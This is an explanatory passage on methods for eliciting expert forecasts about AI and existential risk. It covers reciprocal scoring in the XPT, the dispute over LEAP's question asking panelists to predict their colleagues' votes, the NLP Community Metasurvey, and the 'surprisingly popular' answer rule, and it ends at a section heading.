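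The detailed results also suggest that participants studied the questions more than they studied the panel. On seven of the ten questions, the group scored on real outcomes had a median closer to the superforecasters' median than did the group paid to match them. For new COVID-19 cases in India, for example, the superforecasters' median was about 75,000, the outcome group's was 118,000 and the matching group's was 122,000. The designers want participants to focus on the questions, but the experiment can't show what participants would do if they thought the panel was wrong.

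### Two teams predicting each other

The second study used two-way predictions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records spent two weeks forecasting US deaths from COVID-19. They made a baseline forecast and one for each of 13 policies or combinations of policies, assuming that the government introduced it immediately. This assumption isolates the policy's effect on deaths. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster asked only for the number of deaths "if there is a mask mandate" might give a higher number despite believing that masks save lives.

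The teams agreed closely about which policies were best but badly underestimated the epidemic. Their policy rankings had a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. A combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order came first, with a forecast of more than 40,000 lives saved. Nobody can check that figure, but the baseline forecasts can be compared with actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths that year.

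Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research. Other studies also found that bans on large gatherings had little effect. But several found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. The researchers point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states introduced.

After the tournament, 19 participants, who had been chosen for their accuracy, answered an anonymous survey about their honesty. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, by only about 15% on average. Asked about possible reasons for doing so, seven people said their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they had information it lacked.

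### Reciprocal scoring in the XPT

The XPT tested the method on a larger scale, with questions about the survival of humanity. It had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute. The call for participants, *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament*, advertised questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, with time horizons of less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more.

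The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of either experts or superforecasters, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments before settling on their answers. They gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what others would say, so they could state an unusual belief without making their prediction of the group less accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the prize money was for persuasive arguments, forecasts of possible steps towards extinction and predictions of other people's forecasts, rather than for forecasts of extinction itself.

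The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Both forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. The experts' median was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060.

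Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence confirming their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They found that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

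Across the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risks. One possible explanation is that good judgment leads to both better predictions and lower estimates. If so, the lower estimates deserve more weight.

But the link could also arise without any difference in judgment. Suppose everyone assumes that others agree with them. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% then predicts the superforecasters' median exactly and misses the experts' median by five points. A person who puts it at 25% misses by 24 and 19 points. Someone who predicts zero is wrong by at most six points, but a high prediction can be wrong by far more. If the worried participants were projecting their own views onto others, we would expect them to overestimate, as they did.

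They did make a mistake, since a person who believes 25% can still predict 1% and 6% for the two groups. Getting this wrong after months of discussion suggests that they hadn't listened closely or had overestimated how many people their arguments persuaded. That is a reason to trust them less about their colleagues' views, but it is weaker evidence about their judgment of AI. A better test of that judgment is whether they also do worse on questions that resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the XPT's 172 questions have known answers, so the institute can now begin to check.

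### When the obvious answer beats the best one

The model in which honesty is an equilibrium leaves out the well-known published estimates that most AI forecasters have seen. Suppose everyone has seen ESPAI's date of 2047 for HLMI, and one forecaster's own research points to 2035. If the forecaster considers the two sources equally reliable, the honest answer is 2041, halfway between them. But the other group has seen the 2047 estimate and not this forecaster's research, so 2047 is a better guide to what the group will say.

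Adding the published date to the model shows how far this pulls the answers. If w is the weight that forecasters' own research deserves, and r is the prize's share of their motivation, π/(α + π), then in equilibrium they give their own research a weight of

(1 − r)w / (1 − rw)

In the example, w is one half. With no prize, r is zero and the forecaster answers 2041. If the prize matters as much as being right, the weight falls to one third and the answer becomes 2043. As the prize matters more and more, the answer approaches 2047. Every forecaster does this, so the organiser pays for new research and gets an answer close to the last survey's.

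To discourage people from just looking up an easy answer, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting forecasters who value their reputations, requiring visible contributions to team discussions, and having judges reward well-reasoned explanations. These measures should make people do the research, but they don't remove the incentive to give what they find too little weight. To reduce that incentive, an organiser could make the prize smaller or, as in the XPT, ask for people's own forecasts separately.

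Errors that both groups share are harder to deal with. If both would say 5% when the evidence supports 1%, a person who notices the mistake and answers 1% is penalised, while everyone who answers 5% earns the full prize. Larger groups don't help, just as adding voters doesn't help when they have all read the same poll. Karger and colleagues reply that organisers should use superforecasters, whose records on many kinds of question suggest little bias, so that nobody expects a biased answer from them. But those records come mainly from questions about the near future, and even strong forecasters underestimated COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021.

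Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that agreement between teams is "no guarantee of truth" and may come from shared misconceptions. The XPT had a different problem, because its two groups disagreed. To score well, an expert who firmly believes the risk of extinction is 6% should answer 1% if the organiser scores answers against the superforecasters' forecasts, and 6% if the organiser scores them against the experts'. The organiser's choice of panel therefore largely determines the answers. Asking people to predict each group separately at least keeps the disagreement visible.

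### Paying an expert to hide what they know

Suppose two teams forecast whether an AI system will pass a difficult test by the end of next year. The public evidence suggests a 10% chance. An engineer on one team has seen an unpublished result that raises the chance to 60%, and everyone else would agree if they knew about it. The engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the other team has learned of the result and moved its median forecast to 60%, and a 90% chance that its median is still 10%. The engineer's expected value for the other team's median is therefore 15%.

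| Engineer's answer | Expected penalty, scored on the other team's median | Expected penalty, scored on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.49 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 0.225 | 0.24 |

The engineer's honest answer of 60% is the best one under the ordinary Brier score, but under reciprocal scoring its penalty is ten times that of answering 15%. Telling teammates about the result doesn't help, because they are also paid for predicting the other team. All of them could privately believe 60% and still answer 15%, and the organiser would never find out.

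Karger and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the result, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The engineer should then expect a median of almost 60% and can safely report it.

This works for an overlooked article, which anyone might come across, but much less well for rare knowledge. If each person has a 1% chance of finding the result, the other team has about a 40% chance of finding it, and the engineer's best answer is 30%. If each person has a 0.1% chance, the engineer's best answer is about 12%. Whoever finds the result must also convince at least half of the team. The chances are not independent when the result is a company secret, since everyone on the project knows it and almost nobody else does. An organiser could put people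 from each company on both teams, but a lone researcher with a correct and unpopular theory has no counterpart on the other team.

### Adding questions that resolve

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* also proposes rewarding people for changing others' minds in the right direction. The reward is the improvement in the reader's Brier score. If the engineer's explanation moves a reader from 10% to 40% and the system passes the test, the improvement is 0.9² − 0.6² = 0.45. If the system fails, the reader's score gets worse by 0.4² − 0.1² = 0.15. This gives the engineer a reason to reveal the result, if their employer allows it. But the reward depends on an outcome, so it can't be paid for an argument about 2100. In the XPT, the incentives to persuade also hardly changed anyone's mind.

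Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's main safeguard is to pair the two kinds of score, which they call shadowing. Each time forecasters answer a question about the world, they also predict the other team's median answer. Some questions are about early signs of a long-run danger and resolve within about a year, so the organiser can check whether people who predict their peers well also predict events well, and how quickly that connection fades as the questions look further ahead. The researchers hypothesise that predictions of other people's views will hold up better over long periods than direct forecasts, because people take more care when they know feedback is coming. They would trust the peer scores only as far as those scores reduce random variation, reduce bias or predict real outcomes.

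Shadowing solves the engineer's problem if the organiser also pays for accuracy on next year's test, since 60% is then the best answer to that question. It can also expose a team that agrees with its peers but keeps getting short-run questions wrong. It can't identify someone who is right only about the distant future, because that person's short-run forecasts may look like everyone else's. Its usefulness depends largely on finding early signs that are connected to the long-run danger. Morris lists the value of such indicators among the questions the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to study after the XPT.

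## The dispute over LEAP's question about what its panel will say

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute opened LEAP with a set of questions, one of which asked how the panel's own members would vote at the end of 2030. The report on the results presented the predicted shares of votes as probabilities of the events. Two readers objected, and the institute corrected the text within a month. The two measures are easy to confuse because both are percentages, but for the same expert they can differ by more than ten points.

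### The panel and the question

Over the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 people working on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answer the same questions. The institute sends five or six questions roughly once a month and pays experts $2,000 for a full year of answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

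People with ties to effective altruism, a movement closely linked to AI safety, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of those who responded and 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, which hardly changed the results.

For the question about the vote, panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for the general level of progress. The descriptions cover what AI can do reliably and at reasonable cost, whether or not anyone uses it.

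| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person eight hours | Almost all that take up to five days | AI matches or beats every human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer |
| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, with occasional help | Do the same in any US home without help | Do chores and fix plumbing in any home in the world |
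| Share of votes predicted by the average expert | 28% | 49% | 23% |

The average superforecaster predicted 14% for the rapid scenario, and the average member of the public predicted 26%. This was one of the few cases where the public expected faster progress than the experts did. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 10% to 30%.

The institute plans to hold the vote in December 2030. Panelists read in the question that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel and economists 10%, but in the published results each group makes up about a fifth. The mismatch probably matters little, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of the expert groups. Who will still be answering in 2030 is a bigger unknown, because the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second.

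### A share of votes reported as a chance

In the version released on 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. They contrasted this with the views of AI company leaders, several of whom expected human-level AI or better between 2026 and 2029. Their report also describes the question in two other ways, with panelists giving the probability that the panel would choose each scenario (in a footnote) or forecasting what the average panelist would say (in the summary).

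Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks AGI is extremely unlikely by the early 2030s, looked at the report after someone cited the 23% as a reason to reconsider. Bouchard's forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) came to include three complaints over several weeks. One was that the report sometimes left out the words "best matching". A world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the other two without containing everything in it, so omitting the words overstates what panelists predicted. Connacher Murphy, the report's lead author, accepted this within days.

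Another objection was that the answers didn't seem to be probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure of it would both answer 30%. Bouchard compared this to forecasting that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of winning.

Murphy at first defended calling the figures probabilities, citing reciprocal scoring and proxy scoring. But both methods compare forecasts with what a group believes before the event. LEAP's panelists were predicting votes that people will cast afterwards, when most of the uncertainty about AI in 2030 will be gone.

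The blogger titotal then raised the argument with the institute. By 2 December the institute had revised the sentence to read that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It also corrected its announcement and the report's other references to the result. A few days later titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025).

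The correction fixed the description, but it doesn't establish how panelists understood the question when they answered. The question runs to about three and a half pages, most of it scenarios, and nothing at the end reminds readers what they have to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who answered it, admitted reading it as the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. titotal argues that if the question's authors and a superforecaster could misread it, many other panelists and members of the public probably did too. In that case, the 23% is an average of answers to different questions.

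### Three quantities

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks that 90% of panelists will say "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will say so even if it doesn't. The share of the panel that the expert should expect to say "rapid" is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%

The expert believes there is a 23% chance that AI progress will be rapid, but the correct answer to LEAP's question about what the panel will say is 36%. Most of the difference arises because, in the 77% of futures where progress isn't rapid, a fifth of the panel still says it is.

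In this example, the expected share of panelists who say "rapid" is 36%, but the chance that most of them say it is 23%, because a majority does so only if rapid progress happens. Suppose instead that the expert allows for close calls. In one in ten of the futures without rapid progress, AI comes near enough that 65% of panelists say "rapid", and in the rest 15% do. The average for those futures is still 20%, so the expected share stays at 36%. But the close calls add 7.7 percentage points to the chance of a majority, which rises to about 31%.

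| Quantity | No close calls | Some close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that progress is rapid | 23% | 23% |
| Chance that most panelists say "rapid" | 23% | 31% |
| Expected share of panelists who say "rapid" | 36% | 36% |

(The post by titotal gives the expected share as 20 panelists out of 57, or 35%. Its own head counts, 49 panelists if progress is rapid and 13 if not, would give about 21, or 37%.)

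The best answer also depends on how the organiser scores it. LEAP scores single-number forecasts by their squared error, so forecasters who want to minimize that would do best to report their average expectation. If LEAP used the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result, they would do best to report their median. In the example without close calls, the expert sees a 77% chance that the share will be 20% and a 23% chance that it will be 90%, so the median is 20%.

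| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.113 | 16 points |
| 23% | 0.104 | 18 points |
| 36% | 0.087 | 25 points |

The expert's belief about rapid progress, 23%, isn't the best answer under either rule. The question was harder to answer because the same survey asked for percentiles on other questions, such as AI's score on a mathematics benchmark. A panelist who also gave a 50th percentile for the vote would have answered 20%.

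Bouchard gives the example of a survey that asks what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted again. The share will be close to 0% or 100%. Under LEAP's squared-error rule, a respondent who thinks an eruption 51% likely should still answer 51%. Bouchard reasoned that this respondent should answer 100%, which is right under absolute error. So for an event nobody could dispute, LEAP's rule would make a question about votes equivalent to one about the event. The two questions are not equivalent when informed people can disagree about what has happened, which is likely with scenarios as detailed as LEAP's.

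It is therefore hard to work out from the published 23% how likely experts thought rapid progress was. If they assumed that the future panel would be unanimous and correct, they gave rapid progress a 23% chance. If they expected 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario when progress was rapid, and 10% to choose it when it wasn't, they gave it a 16% chance. Raising that 10% to 20% lowers the chance to only 4%. The chance could also be higher than 23%. If they thought that only half the panel would recognise rapid progress, and that 5% would see it where there was none, they gave it 40%. Such a split is plausible because the rapid scenario includes robots that can repair plumbing. One panelist expected rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robotics, and voters in such a world might well disagree about which scenario fit best.

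### The institute's defence

Murphy and Ezra Karger discussed the criticism with titotal, who reports three arguments in favour of the question. The main one is that it can be scored by counting votes. A forecast about the scenarios themselves has no agreed answer to check against, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which one came true. Without a question of this kind, the institute couldn't find out which experts are good at judging the overall pace of AI.

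Karger also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. As an example, Karger imagined a stubborn panelist called Bob who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Researchers can learn nothing about AI from Bob's own view, but he may know his colleagues well, and a question about them gives him a reason to report what they will say.

Finally, Karger objected that the critics were giving too much weight to one item. The report had five main findings, each with several pieces of evidence, and Karger thought the mistake had no large effect on them. Murphy told Bouchard that LEAP is a portfolio of questions because no single question can do everything, and that some people at the institute find the scenario questions much less convincing than the others.

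Titotal partly agrees on the last point, noting that the criticism concerns only one of the 18 questions and isn't a takedown of the report. But only a handful of the questions are about AI progress in general, and this one came closest to asking whether AI will transform the world within a few years. The institute quoted it twice in its announcement. Readers often take single figures from long reports, and this was an obvious choice.

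The error probably didn't exaggerate the report's conclusion either. Experts who give rapid progress a low chance and expect some panelists to vote wrongly should usually predict a vote share above that chance, as in the worked example. If they answered as asked, their own chance of rapid progress was probably below 23%, which would put them even further from the company leaders. The finding has other support, including the median expert's forecast that white-collar employment will grow by 2% by 2030.

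The scoring argument is a good reason to include a question about votes, but not to leave out the direct one, because answers that can't be scored can still show how opinion changes. In the same wave, LEAP asked how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute told panelists that it would never resolve that question, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. It asked again in 2026 and reports that, among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

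As for Bob, titotal replies that one number can't separate his view of AI from his view of the panel. Two people might both give a 50% chance that the panel will say "rapid". One thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it. The other has a firm view about AI but thinks the panelists will answer at random. Their beliefs about AI differ, but a researcher who sees only their answers can't tell. Karger's argument works for a researcher studying the panel, but readers of the report wanted to know about AI.

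Instead of the single question, titotal suggests asking for the chance of each scenario, the chance that each will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will agree if a given scenario happens. From an expert who gave 23%, 90% and 20%, the institute could calculate the expected share of 36%. The last of these forecasts would be hard to score, because titotal's wording leaves each respondent to judge whether progress was rapid. The institute would have to go back to each respondent in 2030 for that judgment, and people could change it to suit their earlier forecast. Forecasts of the most common choice wouldn't have this problem.

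### Were the scenarios too fast?

Bouchard's original complaint was about the scenarios, and would apply even if the institute had asked for plain probabilities. Bouchard considers even the slowest scenario, labelled "slow", close to AGI and puts the chance of reaching it by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand. People who expect AI to stall have no scenario that describes their view. They may also infer from the label that the organisers consider the "slow" scenario the least that could happen, and raise their other answers.

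Bouchard's best example is household robots. At the end of 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032, although Metaculus's definition includes details that LEAP's doesn't. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimistic forecasts, expected a general-purpose humanoid robot for chores to take about another decade.

Murphy replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, just as it covers worlds faster than the rapid one. More scenarios would have lengthened an already long question, and tired respondents give worse answers. Some panelists had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the average expert expected only 28% of the panel to choose "slow". If experts had considered that scenario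 a very high bar, they should have expected far more votes for it.

Tereick's point is some evidence that most panelists didn't share Bouchard's view of the scenario. It can't rule out an effect of the wording, because the figure for "slow" would also be low if the labels had pushed people towards the faster scenarios. As Bouchard says, if AI Impacts had asked only about tasks or only about occupations, nobody would have known how much ESPAI's dates depend on which one the question asks about.

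LEAP could test this by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI hardly improves. If people already treat "slow" as covering that case, adding the option should lower the predicted votes only for "slow". If the predicted votes for "moderate" and "rapid" also fall, the original list was pushing answers towards faster progress.

Later results have made part of the slow scenario look less ambitious. On 8 May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its benchmark. The model could complete software tasks that take human experts about three hours, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert on the panel gave AI an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks at that rate by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half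 of eight-hour freelance jobs by the end of 2030. Freelance jobs can be messier than benchmark tasks, but for software Bouchard's estimate of one in a thousand looks much too low. Bouchard's argument about robots doesn't depend on software, but the scenarios cover both. Panelists who expect software to advance much faster than robots have to decide how much weight to give each, and guess how the other panelists will weigh them.

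That guess is needed only because the question is about votes. When the Forecasting Research Institute used slow and rapid scenarios again in Wave 9, it asked panelists to assume one of them and estimate the risk of a catastrophe, so nobody had to predict which scenario others would say had occurred.

### When most of the panel will agree that AGI exists

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute again asked about the panel's future opinion, but in a form that avoids some of the earlier problems. It asked whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. A majority either forms or it doesn't, so the answer to the first part is a real probability, and the only open question is which event it refers to.

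The experts' median answer was an 80% chance that the panel will agree. Assuming it does, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year was 2047.

The dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Multiplying each figure by 80% accounts for it, so the chance of agreement by 2050 is 40%, not 50%.

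| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065. If it rises in a straight line between those years, it reaches 50% halfway, in 2057 or 2058, more than seven years after the published median. In the post announcing the results, a heading states that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. The text below it is accurate, but the heading omits both the condition and the panel's verdict, much as the first LEAP report had presented predicted votes as chances of rapid progress.

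The late 2050s are only a rough estimate. If the yearly chance of agreement falls after 2050, as the widening gap between the published dates suggests, the overall chance reaches 50% a little sooner than a straight line implies. A more basic problem is that the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers, and perhaps no single expert gave all of them. Suppose three experts put the chance that the panel ever agrees at 60%, 80% and 90%, and the chance that it does so by 2050, if it ever does, at 50%, 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances of agreement by 2050 are 30%, 24% and 81%, with a median of 30%. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating each expert's overall chance for every year and then taking the median for each year.

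### Recognising AGI late, early or not at all

Even a correct median answer to LEAP's question would be the date of the panel's verdict, whereas ESPAI's 2047 for HLMI is a date for the technology itself. Panelists may take different lengths of time to accept that AGI has arrived, so an expert who expects it in 2045 and thinks a majority will take five years to accept it should answer 2050. An expert who expects AGI in 2053 but thinks the panel will announce it three years too early should also answer 2050.

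A delay seems plausible. LEAP's threshold covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one profession that is hard to automate could hold up agreement for years. People also disagree widely about existing AI. In 2025 some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while Bouchard thought it almost certainly wouldn't by 2030. Bouchard also distinguishes the ability to complete tasks from the ability to learn new ones. Panelists who think only the latter counts as intelligence might refuse to say that AGI exists even when a system meets the institute's definition.

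But the panel could also be early. Few panelists know more than one or two professions first-hand, and those who see AI outperform the best people in their own field may assume it can do the same in other fields. By the 2050s most of the present members will probably have left, and their replacements may have a different idea of what counts.

For the same reason, the 20% chance of no agreement includes futures in which AGI does arrive. It could arrive in the late 2090s and not be accepted by the panel by 2100, or arrive much earlier but never be accepted by most members. The chance of AGI itself could therefore be higher than 80%, or lower if experts think the panel might agree by mistake.

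The threshold is also uncertain, because the institute's post gives two definitions of AGI. The definition in the main text includes the limit on cost and requires a system to meet the 90th-percentile standard on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. A footnote to the mention of AGI timelines instead describes a commercial system that outperforms the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

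The main text connects the 80% directly to its own definition, so panelists probably used that one. If some used the footnote's definition instead, their dates could be earlier or later. The footnote requires beating the best humans, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile and points to a later date. But it sets no limit on cost and doesn't require success in every occupation, so an expensive system that fails in a few professions could meet it years before meeting the main text's definition.

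## Asking for both a personal view and a prediction of colleagues' views

LEAP's organisers could not tell what a panelist thought about AI from the share of votes the panelist predicted. Adding one question about the panelist's own view solves that problem. Comparing the two answers also shows whether a view has more or fewer supporters than people in the field suppose. Some researchers use this difference to find correct answers that most respondents get wrong, which works only if people know something about each other's opinions.

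### What NLP researchers expected of their colleagues

In the NLP Community Metasurvey of May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and what share of active NLP researchers they thought would agree. Respondents could decline to take a side but had no neutral option. For the predictions, they chose one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. "Active" meant having co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people met that condition, and 327 of them (5%) completed the survey.

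The table shows the five largest errors and the three results most directly related to AGI and catastrophe. The average predictions use the midpoint of each range, so 40–60% counts as 50%.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other sciences | 53% | 82% |
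| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 64% | 86% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent developments are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |

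Respondents thought that nearly half of the field believed in scaling, but only about one in six did. They underestimated agreement on the question about other sciences, where only 11% chose the range that contained the actual result.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views on AGI almost exactly. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers know the subject is controversial, but someone with no idea what colleagues think might also predict about 50%. Predicting 50% for all 32 statements would have given an average error of 17 percentage points. The respondents' average predictions were off by 12 points, so they knew something about each other's views but not a great deal. Their average predictions ranged only from 35% to 73%, while actual agreement ranged from 17% to 89%. Respondents were better at judging which side was larger, and got this right for 25 of the 30 statements where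 one side had a majority.

Individual respondents' predictions were less accurate than the average of the group's predictions. Michael and colleagues report that people who were "completely confident" in their predictions missed by 20.9 points on average, more than any other group. Those who were "slightly confident" missed by the least, 18.5 points. An organiser would therefore gain nothing by giving more weight to confident predictions.

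Some of the apparent errors may come from the sample, because respondents were predicting the views of the whole field and 73% of them worked in academia. For example, they predicted that 61% would agree that private firms have too much influence, and 77% did. Agreement was 82% among academics and 58% among people in industry, so a sample with more people from industry would have come closer to the prediction. But about seven in eight respondents would have had to work in industry to bring agreement down to 61%. The sample can't explain the error about other sciences, since even in industry 68% agreed that NLP should draw on them more.

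The choice of statements probably made researchers look worse at predicting their colleagues' views than they are. One of the organisers recalls in the forum post *Survey of NLP Researchers* that people who tested early versions pushed the wording towards claims that seemed controversial. A popular claim seems controversial only when people don't realise it is popular, so this way of choosing statements favours claims whose popularity people misjudge.

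An accurate prediction also doesn't show that researchers understood what their colleagues meant. According to the same post, respondents interpreted the statement about catastrophe in many ways. One interpretation was that a system fails in unfamiliar conditions and launches weapons. Others told the organisers that they would have agreed with a less extreme comparison than nuclear war. The 36% who agreed were not all thinking of the same event, and neither were the people who predicted 37%.

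Misjudging colleagues' views has practical effects. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they believe reviewers don't value it. If most reviewers do value it, a survey could correct the mistake just by publishing respondents' own views alongside their predictions of colleagues' views.

### Guessing other people's forecasts

Predicting how many colleagues will agree with a statement is different from predicting what probability they will give. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested a prediction about probabilities with a survey in 2021. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. The survey went to about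 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. Of the 19 who named one of the five organisations and described themselves as safety or strategy researchers, 11 (58%) answered a similar question with a probability above 10%.

With only 19 people, the true share could easily have been 40% or 75%. Bensinger first made the prediction in 2017 and thought opinion in the field had probably changed since then. People who know this small community can also err in the other direction. Before seeing the results, one reader guessed that the median answer to the same question would be 10%, and it was 20%.

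In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues ran a larger test, reported in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and 825 US adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel things from its own point of view. As in ESPAI, each respondent was randomly assigned either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents then guessed both the median answer of AI researchers and the median answer of the public to the middle question in their format.

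| Question | AI researchers' median | What researchers guessed it was | Public's median | What researchers guessed it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Year with a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2040 |

In the fixed-years format, where respondents gave a probability for a set year, the typical researcher guessed that colleagues saw a 50% chance of AI having experiences by 2034. The colleagues' typical answer was 25%. The public also guessed 50% for researchers. In the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents gave a year for a set probability, the typical researcher correctly guessed that colleagues would say 2050, while the public guessed they would say 2035.

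Dreksler and colleagues can't tell whether the errors come from the format or from something particular to this subject. One likely reason for the guesses of 50% is that people choose the middle of the scale when they don't know, and a question about years has no obvious middle. If so, the fixed-years format made researchers look more mistaken about each other than they were. Even in the other format, researchers were accurate only as a group, and their individual guesses varied widely. A quarter guessed 2034 or earlier for their colleagues, and another quarter guessed 2060 or later.

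ESPAI respondents reported how much they disagree with the typical researcher about HLMI, but not what date they think that researcher would give, so nobody can check whether the 44% who reported little disagreement, or the 56% who reported more, were right. Adding "Do you expect HLMI earlier or later than the typical researcher?" would help. If people judged their colleagues accurately, roughly as many should say "earlier" as "later". If 80% said "earlier", researchers would generally expect HLMI sooner than their colleagues realise.

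### Finding the right answer when most people are wrong

An organiser can use such mistakes to improve the survey's conclusions. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking people for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. The organiser then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more people gave than respondents predicted. For a yes-or-no question, that is "yes" if the share of "yes" answers is above the average prediction and "no" if it is below.

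Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to say yes, because they understand how easy the mistake is. Both groups therefore predict a larger majority for "yes" than there actually is.

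By contrast, most people correctly say that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Prelec and colleagues built simple models of the two questions, in which respondents reason perfectly from what they know, to show that counting votes and measuring confidence aren't enough to distinguish the two cases.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital? | Is Columbia the capital? |
|---|---|---|
| People who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
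| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Yes answers predicted by those who answer yes | 86% | 50% |
| Yes answers predicted by those who answer no | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are the same for both questions, so any method that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer and get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions, because 67% is fewer yes answers than people expected for Philadelphia and more than they expected for Columbia.

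### Why the rule works

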